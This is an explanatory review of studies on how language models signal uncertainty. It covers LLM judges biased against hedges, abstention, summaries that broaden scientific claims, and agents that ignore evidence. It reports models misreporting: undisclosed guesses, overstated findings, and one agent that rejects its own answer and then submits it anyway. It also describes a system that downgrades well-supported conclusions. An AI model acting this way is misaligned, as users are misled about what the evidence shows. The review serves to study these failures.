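To check the judge, the researchers hand-labelled 300 answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, using half to develop the judge and half to test it. The judge's labels matched the human labels 88% of the time. It found 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the answers it labelled as abstentions were correctly labelled. GPT-4o was about as accurate when used as the judge, but it found fewer of the abstentions (77%) and was correct more often when it labelled an answer as one (96%).

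The judge's prompt also includes a label for whether the question calls for abstention, with a warning that the label may be wrong. Because the label describes the question rather than the answer, a judge that relied on it might credit a model with abstaining when it did not.

The best-known result from *AbstentionBench* is that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average. This figure comes from two open models, each compared with the model it was built from:

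| | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, the same model trained to reason | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, the same model trained to reason | 80% | 43% |

The average drop is 24 percentage points, so the reasoning models abstained about a third less often. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the judge made the same kinds of errors for every model, they would shrink a true difference by about a quarter. But the hand-labelled answers did not come from reasoning models, so the judge's error rate may be different on those models' answers. The result also may not apply to reasoning models in general, since OpenAI's o1 abstained on 66% of the questions that called for abstaining, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

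Kirichenko and colleagues also gave the judge the text that the two reasoning models wrote before answering. The judge detected more expressions of uncertainty there than in the final answers. A model can therefore express a doubt in its reasoning and omit it from the final answer, which is the part most users read, so a rating of explicitness should specify which text it covers.

### Turning hedges into numbers

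To test whether hedges are calibrated, researchers must first decide what probability each one expresses. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people to interpret 14 phrases, such as "likely" and "almost certain". Each question used one phrase to describe how certain a speaker was of something, for instance that her boss had two pets. Participants estimated the probability the speaker had in mind, in steps of five percentage points.

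People as a group ranked the phrases consistently, but individuals often chose different numbers for the same phrase. A participant's answer matched that of another randomly chosen participant only about 18% of the time. Always choosing the most popular number for each phrase would have raised this to 28%. Seven of the ten language models tested did significantly better than the average person, and the best, Gemini, reached 25%. Models can therefore estimate what a typical reader takes "likely" to mean, though no single number fits every reader.

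The models did less well when they could judge for themselves whether a statement was true. Belem and colleagues repeated the test with true and false statements about general knowledge. The speaker's phrase was the same in both cases, so the truth of the statement should not have affected the numbers. Yet the six best models gave numbers 7 points lower, on average, for false statements. People showed a much smaller difference. An LLM judge with this bias could read "probably powers of two" as more doubtful if it judged the rule to be wrong, so its rating of explicitness would partly reflect correctness.

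Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, studied answers rather than single phrases. They had GPT-5 and three other models write answers at five levels of confidence, then collected five human ratings from 0 to 100 for each of 10,000 answers. The table shows how well different methods predicted each answer's average human rating. The typical error is the square root of the reported mean squared error.

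| Method | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, asked how decisive the answer is | 16.7 |
| GPT-5, asked directly for a confidence score | 13.5 |
| Small model trained on the intended confidence levels | 9.2 |
| Small model trained on human ratings | 7.1 |

These errors look small partly because the researchers discarded most of the disagreement. They identified raters who had followed the instructions, averaged those raters' scores for each intended level, and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of that average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. They then tested the methods on the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, but others may have come from people who read a hedge differently. The trained models predict an average of the ratings that were kept, so their errors may be much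 larger for an individual reader.

### Does a hedge mean the same thing each time?

A model could use "perhaps" in an unusual way and still be informative if it always used the word at the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this kind of consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the same question again several times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted it:

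internal confidence = 1 − share of new answers that contradict the sentence

The value of a hedge is the average internal confidence of the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the value of "I think" is 0.7.

When Liu and Cohan used these values to predict internal confidence on new questions from the same set, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set of questions, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who had learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one subject could therefore be far off on another.

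Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across sets, at 0.12. But its hedges differed very little in value, so its error would be small even if its choice of hedge carried almost no information.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across tasks when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. When they left it out, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, although it did not fall for Qwen3 1.7B. For most of the models, then, the difference between hedging and not hedging was more dependable than the difference between one hedge and another. Rating whether an answer admits uncertainty with a "yes" or "no" may therefore be easier to defend than giving each hedge a precise number.

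Asking a model for a number does not solve the problem. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 30 open models that rated their own answers from 0 to 10. On multiple-choice and similar tasks, the researchers compared each rating with the token probability of the chosen answer. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. The correlation rose to 0.48 when they averaged both measures for each combination of task, model and prompt, mainly because instruction-tuned models scored higher on both. The higher figure overstates how much the rating reveals about any one answer.

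Zhang and colleagues tested stated confidence, not hedging. They warn that token probabilities are imperfect and may themselves be miscalibrated. A low correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities shows that they disagree, but not which better predicts accuracy.

### Judges that mark hedged answers wrong

Researchers often need a judge to decide whether an answer is correct before they can assess its confidence. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges affect that decision by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers that people had already marked right or wrong. The judges received a list of accepted answers, so they only had to check whether the content matched. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict on answers written by GPT-4.

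| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 48% | 47% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 92% | 68% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 77% | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 89% | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 74% | 82% | 89% |

Hedging made most of the judges more likely to call an answer wrong, whether or not it was correct. Llama 3 8B rejected about half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and became slightly more lenient.

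People given the same task did not treat "I cannot provide a definitive answer" as a refusal when the right name followed it. They made the correct decision 87.3% of the time for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, a difference of one decision in 300.

This bias can make useless hedges look informative. About 84% of the GPT-4 answers in the table were right. If a model with that accuracy hedged half of its answers at random, GPT-4o as the judge would mark about 81% of the plain answers correct, but only 64% of the hedged ones. A researcher would conclude that the model hedges when it is likely to be wrong, although the judge's bias caused the whole difference.

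The same bias against hedging can reverse the result when a judge compares two models. Llama 3 70B had been one of the steadier judges of single answers. It chose the stronger of two GPT models in 59% of comparisons, but in only 23% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers.

All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to newer ones. The study asked the judges whether answers were correct, and a judge might behave differently when asked whether an answer admits uncertainty. Anyone who uses a newer judge can run a similar test by adding hedges to answers whose correct verdicts they already know.

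### Which errors the judge makes

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) distinguish between two errors a judge can make, marking a right answer wrong and marking a wrong answer right. How much either error distorts a study of confidence depends on how confident the model was in that answer, so the judge's overall accuracy does not show how large the distortion will be.

Suppose a model gives two right answers with 90% and 80% confidence and two wrong answers with 30% and 20%. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the model's score for separating them is 1. Now suppose the judge grades three of the four answers correctly. If its one mistake is to mark the 80% answer wrong, the score stays at 1. If it marks the 90% answer wrong instead, the score falls to 0.67, because the only answer still marked right has higher confidence than just two of the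 three marked wrong.

Ilia and Aziz examined this effect with seven measures of confidence, four small open models and a range of automated judges, from exact string matching to GPT-5.4 mini. When people judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, stated confidence was the best of the seven measures, with a score of 0.92. The automated judges that agreed most with people lowered that score by 0.11 on average. Mid-quality judges lowered it by 0.22, which put stated confidence about fourth. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the worst judges made the least useful measure look like one of the best.

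These results come from only 100 questions per data set, so the exact rankings could change with a larger sample. But the risk is widespread. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used an automated judge, but only 14 of those checked it against human verdicts. They recommend comparing how confidence measures rank under human and automated verdicts, because two judges with similar accuracy can produce different rankings.

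Two judges of explicitness could also have the same accuracy but favour different models, if one misses qualifications without hedge words and the other accepts every "may" as one.

### Why each part needs its own agreement figure

Before trusting any judge, a researcher needs to know whether people agree on the right rating. The percentage of matching ratings is a poor measure of this when a feature is rare, because two raters who nearly always say "no" will usually match. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

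kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters apply the four-part rubric to 100 answers. They might produce the following results for two of its columns:

| | Both say yes | Only one says yes | Both say no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits uncertainty | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| States an assumption | 1 | 10 | 89 | 90% | 0.11 |

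In each row, the raters disagree on ten answers, five marked only by one rater and five only by the other. They clearly agree on what counts as admitting uncertainty. For assumptions, each rater marked six answers but they had only one in common, so their agreement is little better than chance. An average over the whole rubric would hide this, and a researcher might then use ratings that are mostly noise to compare how often models state assumptions.

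Published studies suggest that agreement varies in this way. Pei and Jurgens used Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, and found agreement of 0.67 on overall certainty but an average of 0.57 on its six aspects. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, the average kappa between human raters was 0.79 for plain answers and 0.68 for hedged ones, although the raters' accuracy barely changed. Different people rated the two sets of answers, so part of the gap in kappa may be due to chance. Ilia and Aziz had two people check some of their answers, and the kappa was 0.88 for ordinary trivia questions but 0.75 for deliberately ambiguous ones.

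## Do models say what the evidence cannot show and what they assume?

There seems to be no study that rates what models write by default when asked to generalise from a few examples, so the evidence comes from related tasks, such as answering a question that is missing a detail or summarising someone else's research.

### Guesses that read like ordinary answers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a question leaves out the person or thing it is about. They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each that omitted this detail but had the same correct answer. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They gave both versions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b.

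When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. They answered the other 471 prompts, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

Only 27 of the 471 answers (5.7%) stated which person or thing the model had assumed, or noted that context was missing. Together with the requests for clarification, these would have alerted a user to the missing context in roughly 37% of cases. The researchers found the 27 answers by string matching, so they may have missed some with unusual wording. But even if there were three times as many, more than four-fifths of the answers would still not disclose the guess.

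This figure applies to few-example generalisation only by analogy. Someone who asks about "this chief" could easily supply the missing name, but someone who shows a model 16, 2 and 32 may have no more information to give. A missing name is also arguably easier to notice than a second rule that fits the numbers. Models therefore probably do not state their assumptions much more often when they infer a rule than when a name is missing, but Sadi and colleagues did not test this.

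They also had two raters judge how certain each answer sounded. An answer counted as hedged if it contained words like "I think" or "might", and as assertive if it contained words like "definitely". All other answers, including plain statements, fell in a middle level called "qualified". Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. The table shows how often the models hedged.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
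|---|---|---|
| Complete question | 8.2% | 22.3% |
| Key detail missing | 16.4% | 27.3% |

The models hedged more often when they were wrong, but only slightly more often in wrong guesses about incomplete questions than in other wrong answers. The difference in the last column could easily be due to chance.

Sadi and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC here is the probability that, in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one sounds less certain, with a tie counting as half. Like the ranking score for scientific hypotheses, it is 0.5 when the separation is no better than chance.

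Across both versions of the questions, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If each wrong answer is paired with each right one, only the wrong answer is hedged in about 22% of pairs, only the right one in about 8%, and the other 70% are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.22 + 0.70/2, or 0.57. The paper's figure, which also takes the assertive answers into account, is 0.56.

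The score is low mainly because the models rarely hedged. They hedged only a quarter of their wrong answers, and even if they had hedged none of their right ones, the score would have been only 0.62. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% compared with 40%), but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still have accepted three-quarters of the errors.

The study probably understates how often models hedge. Its "qualified" level included answers with "likely" or "generally", which a broader definition would count as hedges. The models were also told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged qualifications. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. The raters' agreement on this scale was poor at first (kappa 0.50) and became perfect only after they reread the definitions and scored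 the answers again.

### Conclusions that go further than the study

A model can also leave out limits stated in the evidence. Suppose a study includes this sentence: "Over eight weeks, the 24 adults who took the tablet slept 30 minutes longer than those who took a placebo." A model might summarise this as "The tablet helps people sleep longer." The summary omits the number of people, the length of the study and the comparison with a placebo, and it turns a result about 24 adults into a claim about people in general.

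Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for changes of this kind in 4,900 summaries by 10 models. Most were summaries of abstracts, the short overviews at the start of scientific papers, and 600 were of full articles. Two researchers checked each original and each summary for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- A generic claim describes a whole category without saying how many of its members it covers, as in "The tablet helps people sleep longer."
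- A present-tense claim turns what happened in a study into something that holds now. "The tablet increased sleep" becomes "The tablet increases sleep."
- An action-guiding claim turns a finding into advice, such as "Doctors should offer the tablet."

A text counted as broad if it contained at least one of these. The main measure was the number of broad summaries minus the number of broad originals. Of the 100 medical abstracts used to test the newer models, 20 were already broad. Llama 3.3 70B produced 89 broad summaries when given a plain request, so it scored 69%.

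The three prompts were a plain request for a summary, an instruction to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

The paper's headline range of 26% to 73% covers the first three models across the three prompts. It understates how often they broadened narrow conclusions, because the percentages include 20 abstracts that were already broad and so could not count as broadened. When told to avoid inaccuracies, Llama broadened 73 (91%) of the 80 abstracts that had only narrow conclusions.

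Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for most models, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Overall, it multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion (the chance of a broad one divided by the chance of a narrow one) by 1.9. The researchers tried only one wording of the request, which did not mention sample sizes, doses or study length. A prompt that did might have worked better.

The models much less often made the opposite error, narrowing conclusions that were broad in the original. Given a plain request, each of the six newer models did this with two to five conclusions.

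In the summarising task, the scientists have already drawn a conclusion and stated its limits, so the model only has to preserve them, whereas a model that infers a rule from a few observations has to work out the limits itself. The studies behind the abstracts also often had far more than a handful of participants. Several models dropped limits they had just read, but the results don't show how often models would identify limits that nobody had written down.

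### Is broader wording a mistake?

Some of the changes models make when summarising research clearly matter. One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A doctor who read only the summary would not know that the evidence covered only 26 weeks and two doses.

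Other changes that counted as broadening are much smaller. One abstract stated that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower rate of certain cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary still specified adults with obesity and the comparison with people who had no surgery, but changed "was associated" to "is associated". The measure counts this change the same as the one about dulaglutide.

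Verb tense may account for much of the measure. For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee report the same number of newly broad summaries as summaries that moved from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. Some overlap is expected because generic claims are in the present tense by definition, but a score that follows tense this closely can't be used to distinguish a serious exaggeration from a stylistic change.

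In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch makes a related objection. He argues that the study measures how far a summary departs from the wording of an abstract, usually the most cautious part of a paper. Readers often want a summary to explain what a result means, and scientists themselves generalise more freely in their discussion sections. In his view, the study shows that models depart from the text but not that their claims are unreasonable.

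Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims, and they state that generalising is often legitimate. Utrecht University's news item about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, goes further than the paper by describing the results as "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

However, one of the study's comparisons does not depend only on abstracts. It uses short summaries of 100 clinical articles that medical experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. These summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high as in the experts' summaries. A summary can therefore be useful to its readers without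 broadening the result, although Grawitch points out that experts writing for doctors are especially cautious.

Whether a change of tense matters also depends on how people read it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate one-sentence findings, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Each finding appeared in generic, past-tense or hedged form. Laypeople rated the generic findings as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still.

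This gives some support to the concern about generic wording, because a scientist may read "statins reduce the risk" as a narrower claim than a patient does. But the experiment tested how people and models rate generic sentences, not whether the newer models still write them when they summarise research.

There seems to be no systematic replication of the summary study on models from 2026. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a single article, and the same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear, though he describes this as anecdotal. The newest models in the original study date from early 2025, so its percentages may not apply to current systems.

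Hedging did not prevent these omissions. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broadened claims contained a hedge. In one case, Llama wrote that a study "suggests" one drug prevents blood clots after joint surgery better than another, but left out that the study followed patients for only 90 days.

### Conclusions that are too weak

A writer can correct the claim "The tablet helps people sleep longer" by weakening it to "The tablet may help people sleep longer" or by narrowing it to "In a study of 24 adults, those who took the tablet for eight weeks slept longer." The narrower claim needs little hedging because the study directly supports it. A system that weakens every claim about a limited sample would treat the narrower claim as doubtful too.

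*CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) found this error in a small pilot benchmark of 96 conclusions that someone might draw from 16 groups of related papers, mostly about testing AI systems. People labelled 61 of the conclusions "moderate", meaning that the papers directly supported them, and 35 "weak", meaning that the support was partial, indirect or contested. Under their guidelines, limited scope was no reason to downgrade a conclusion. If a conclusion claimed only that one method beat another on a particular test, and the papers showed this, it counted as moderate even if nobody had tried the method elsewhere.

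Fu and colleagues then built a system, also called CalBrief, that used a language model to extract information from the papers and a fixed rule to decide the strength of each conclusion. Roughly, the rule worked in this order:

1. If no paper supported the conclusion, the label was "insufficient evidence".
2. If the papers lacked a relevant kind of evidence, such as a test in another setting, or if a mismatch between the test and the claimed ability remained unresolved, the label was "uncertain".
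3. If papers of at least two complementary types supported the conclusion and no serious gap remained, the label was "moderate".
4. In all other cases, the label was "weak".

The rule labelled 3 of the 96 conclusions correctly. Labelling every conclusion "moderate" would have got 61 right. The system downgraded 59 of the 61 moderate conclusions, 21 of them to "insufficient evidence". It also downgraded 33 of the 35 weak conclusions to that level.

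Fu and colleagues trace many of these errors to the rule requiring evidence that the conclusion did not need. For example, papers about a benchmark seldom include results from real-world use. Their absence is a good reason to reject a claim about real-world use, but not a claim about the benchmark alone.

Part of the low score comes from the marking. The human labels were all either "moderate" or "weak", so the system's answers of "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" always counted as wrong. If both counted as "weak", the system would get 37 of the 96 right. That is still much worse than labelling everything "moderate", so most of its excessive caution was real.

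The choice of labels also affected models that did not use the rule. Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash to label the same conclusions with two labels and then with all four. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "moderate" and "weak" equal weight. The models' average score fell from 0.53 with two labels to 0.22 with four. This drop is 63% of the gap between their two-label score and the full system's score of 0.04. Telling the models about gaps in the evidence made almost no further difference.

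But a model that answers "uncertain" when the evidence is thin is not necessarily wrong. When the researchers counted the two extra labels as "weak", Claude Sonnet's best score rose to 0.65, above the 0.56 it got with only two labels. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash recovered most of their loss but did not improve on their two-label scores. So for at least one model, the extra labels preserved useful information that the strict marking had hidden.

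CalBrief is weak evidence about how models express uncertainty by default, because the study is small and its most cautious decisions came from a rule that people wrote. But the rule never upgraded a weak conclusion to "moderate", so a test that measured only overstatement would have given it a perfect score.

### Evidence that agents collect but do not use

A model can only mention a conflict in the evidence if it has taken the conflict into account. This is easier to check when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in steps, using tools and seeing the result of each action. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks. Some tasks mainly involved following a procedure, such as setting up a simulation. Others required the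 agent to infer something hidden from a limited number of observations, such as how resistors were connected, based on the resistance measured between pairs of points.

The tasks with hidden answers resemble few-example generalisation, although the agent chooses many of its own observations. To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers coded their traces, which record each agent's messages, actions and results. They coded only a sample of the runs, apparently 626 traces, from a set-up in which the agent writes out its reasoning before each action. The study's well-known percentages therefore do not cover all 25,000 runs.

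Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded each trace in two stages. It first labelled the parts, for example as a hypothesis, a test, evidence or a judgement about what the evidence meant. It then linked them, with links such as "this test addresses that hypothesis" or "this evidence contradicts that hypothesis". It had to support each label and link with a quotation from the trace.

A program then searched the resulting diagrams for set patterns. It counted a piece of evidence as ignored if it had no link to any later hypothesis or judgement, and it counted a revision after refutation if the agent replaced a contradicted hypothesis with a new one. Agents ignored at least one piece of evidence in 68% of traces, revised a hypothesis after refutation in 26%, and stated a hypothesis they never tested in 53%.

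These figures are easy to misread. A trace counts towards the 68% even if the agent used all but one of its results, so longer traces are more likely to qualify. If an agent overlooked one result in 20 at random, 64% of traces with 20 results would contain ignored evidence. This may explain an odd pattern in the results for each model:

| | Ignored evidence | Revised after refutation | Left a contradiction unresolved |
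|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 21% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 13% | 8% |

Claude performed best on the tasks and revised its hypotheses most often, but it also had the highest rate of ignored evidence. It tended to make more tool calls than the other models, so it had more results to overlook. Some of those results may not have needed follow-up, since a list of files, for example, often has no bearing on a scientific conclusion. Evidence went unused in 82% of traces from procedural tasks, compared with 60% of traces from tasks where the agent had to test hypotheses.

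Agents revised their hypotheses in 26% of traces. Many of the other 74% may not be refusals to revise, because the evidence may never have contradicted the agent's hypothesis. The last column is a better guide to stubbornness, and it is lower than the 68% might suggest. The paper's appendix is also inconsistent about these numbers. One passage puts revision after refutation at 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, far below the values in the appendix's table.

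The coding method may have raised the measured rate of ignored evidence. Claude read the traces in overlapping sections of 20 messages, which makes it hard to link a result to a use much later in the trace. It was also told to leave out any link it was unsure about. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels and links. This is good evidence that the links Claude added were correct, but evidence counts as ignored when a link is missing, and such a review is less likely to catch missing links.

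Individual traces show the problem more clearly. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out a molecule's structure from spectral measurements. It proposed an ester and simulated the spectrum it would produce. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogen atoms, while the matching signal in the real data came from three. The agent wrote that the molecule therefore could not be that ester. Two messages later, it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the same ester as its final answer. A user who saw only the submitted structure would not have known that any of the evidence counted against it.

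## What happens to the answer when the evidence changes slightly?

The agent that submitted its original ester despite a contradictory measurement gave a stable answer, but it should have changed it. Stability is desirable only when the change in the evidence doesn't matter. Before testing for stability, a researcher has to work out how far each change should move the answer.

Suppose a machine has worked s times in n trials. With a uniform prior, the Beta update gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it works on the next trial. If one of the successes had been a failure, the probability would be s/(n + 2), which is 1/(n + 2) lower.

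| Trials, all successful | Chance of another success | If one trial had failed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.969 | 0.938 | 0.031 |
| 300 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.003 |

A fall of 20 percentage points is correct with three trials but more than six times too large with 30. The correct fall also depends on the kind of change. After three successes, adding a failure lowers the chance of success to 4/6, or 0.67, while removing a success lowers it only to 3/4, or 0.75.

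An inferred rule can change more abruptly than an estimated rate. Suppose the examples are 16, 2 and 32, and the only candidate rules are "powers of two" and "even numbers". Replacing 32 with 8 changes nothing, because 8 also fits both rules. Replacing 32 with 34 lowers the probability of "powers of two" to zero. Both edits change only one number, so the size of an edit doesn't show how much the answer should change.

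### Separate scores for invariance and responsiveness

A good reasoner needs to keep its answer the same when a change in the evidence carries no information (invariance), and to shift it in the right direction and by the right amount when the change does carry information (responsiveness).

| Change to the prompt | What the answer should do |
|---|---|
| The same facts in different words | Stay the same |
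| Independent observations in a different order | Stay the same |
| An irrelevant sentence added | Stay the same |
| A counterexample added | Move away from the rule |
| An observation removed | Usually become less certain |
| A source turns out to be less reliable | Depend less on that source |

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the first row by arguing that confidence should concern the state of the world, which rephrasing does not change.

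The second row applies only if the observations are independent. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) illustrates this with two psychology experiments. In one, people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three items, and the order of their earlier choices carried no information. In the other, each new offer of money depended on the person's last answer, so the experiment could never have produced a shuffled record. The researchers shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. Models fine-tuned for the task correctly gave almost the same predictions in every order in the first experiment and different ones in the second.

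A simple score for each property compares a model's probability before and after a change (p₁ and p₂) with the correct probabilities (q₁ and q₂):

invariance error = average size of p₂ − p₁, over changes that carry no information

responsiveness = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ (q₂ − q₁), for a change that does carry information

The best values are 0 for the invariance error and 1 for responsiveness. A responsiveness above 1 is an overreaction, and a negative value means that the model moved the wrong way. Here are four invented models that predict whether the machine with three successes will work again:

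| | Original prompt | Reworded | One success changed to a failure | Invariance error | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Jumpy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

The fixed model would get a perfect score on a test of invariance alone, although its answers don't depend on the evidence. The overconfident model gets the maximum on both scores even though its probabilities are always 0.15 too high, so these scores can't replace a test of calibration.

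The scores are easier to interpret if researchers repeat the original prompt several times and make only one change at a time. If a model's probability varies by 0.05 when the prompt stays the same, an average movement of 0.05 after rewording is not evidence that the wording mattered. *Order Matters* (2025) keeps a fixed ordering rule while changing the examples, to separate the effect of choosing different examples from the effect of reordering them.

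Responsiveness also requires a known correct answer. In most realistic tasks, a researcher can judge only whether the answer moved in a sensible direction.

### Rewording, moving and removing evidence

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) tested both properties in the same study. Each scenario had three possible states and a known correct posterior. The models were GPT-4.1 mini and one listed as GPT-4.0-mini, which is probably GPT-4o mini given its version date. Dixon read the token probabilities of the permitted responses, then converted them into a posterior with a correction fitted on other scenarios.

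An estimate counted as unchanged if it moved by less than a margin Dixon had set in advance. Movement was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

| Change | What Dixon measured | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.0-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same information, reworded | Estimate unchanged | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions of the states | Estimate unchanged | 70.8% | 81.3% |
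| Evidence removed | Increase in error | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| One observation contradicted | Estimate moved in the right direction | 95.8% | 100% |

The models handled rewording well but a new layout less well. Dixon calls the second change a reordering, but it moved the whole block of evidence earlier in the prompt and kept the observations in the same order. The result shows that layout matters, but not whether the order of independent observations would affect the models' answers.

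Removing the evidence increased the error by a large amount compared with the usual average of about 0.04 on new scenarios. This shows that the models had been using the evidence, but not that they became as unsure as they should have without it, because any model that uses evidence will do worse when it is missing. Removing the stated prior had no clear effect on average, even though a posterior also depends on the prior. The study may have been too small to detect an effect.

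The contradictions were an easy test of responsiveness because Dixon replaced one observation with whichever value would change the correct posterior most, and the reported success rate measures only the direction of the change. Adding an irrelevant administrative sentence moved the models' token probabilities a little over a quarter as far as a contradiction did. It barely moved the corrected estimates, although the margins of error were wide.

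The layout and wording tests used 24 scenarios, each run twice, so 93.8% is 45 cases out of 48. The contradiction test used only 12. The results are also for the corrected estimates, which an ordinary user never sees. Before the correction, the spread of the token probabilities had essentially no correlation with the true uncertainty (−0.001). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.74. An uncorrected model could therefore be stable under rewording and still give a poor indication of how uncertain it should be.

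### Recognising a reliable source without relying on it

In Dixon's contradictions, the observation changes. A model should also respond when the observation stays the same but its source becomes less trustworthy. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this with invented situations in which one source supports answer A and another supports answer B. In one version, seven of the first source's eight earlier reports were correct, compared with four of eight for the second. The other version swaps these records and changes nothing else.

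If A and B are the only possibilities, start out equally likely, and the sources make errors independently, then a uniform prior on each source's accuracy gives the better source an 8/10 chance of being right and the other a 5/10 chance. A source that is right half the time gives no evidence for either answer, so the better source's answer has a probability of 0.8. Swapping the records should raise the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.8, and a model that always chooses the more probable answer should switch from A to B every time.

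The researchers do not mark either choice as correct, because other assumptions are possible. Their score is the percentage of cases in which the model chooses B when B's source has the better record, minus the percentage in which it chooses B when A's source does. In a separate chat, they asked each model which source had the better record. The last column below shows how large the shift was when only the order of the reports in the text changed.

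| | Identified the better record | Shift after swapping records | Shift after changing text order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.2 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 1.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 2.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 13.8 points |
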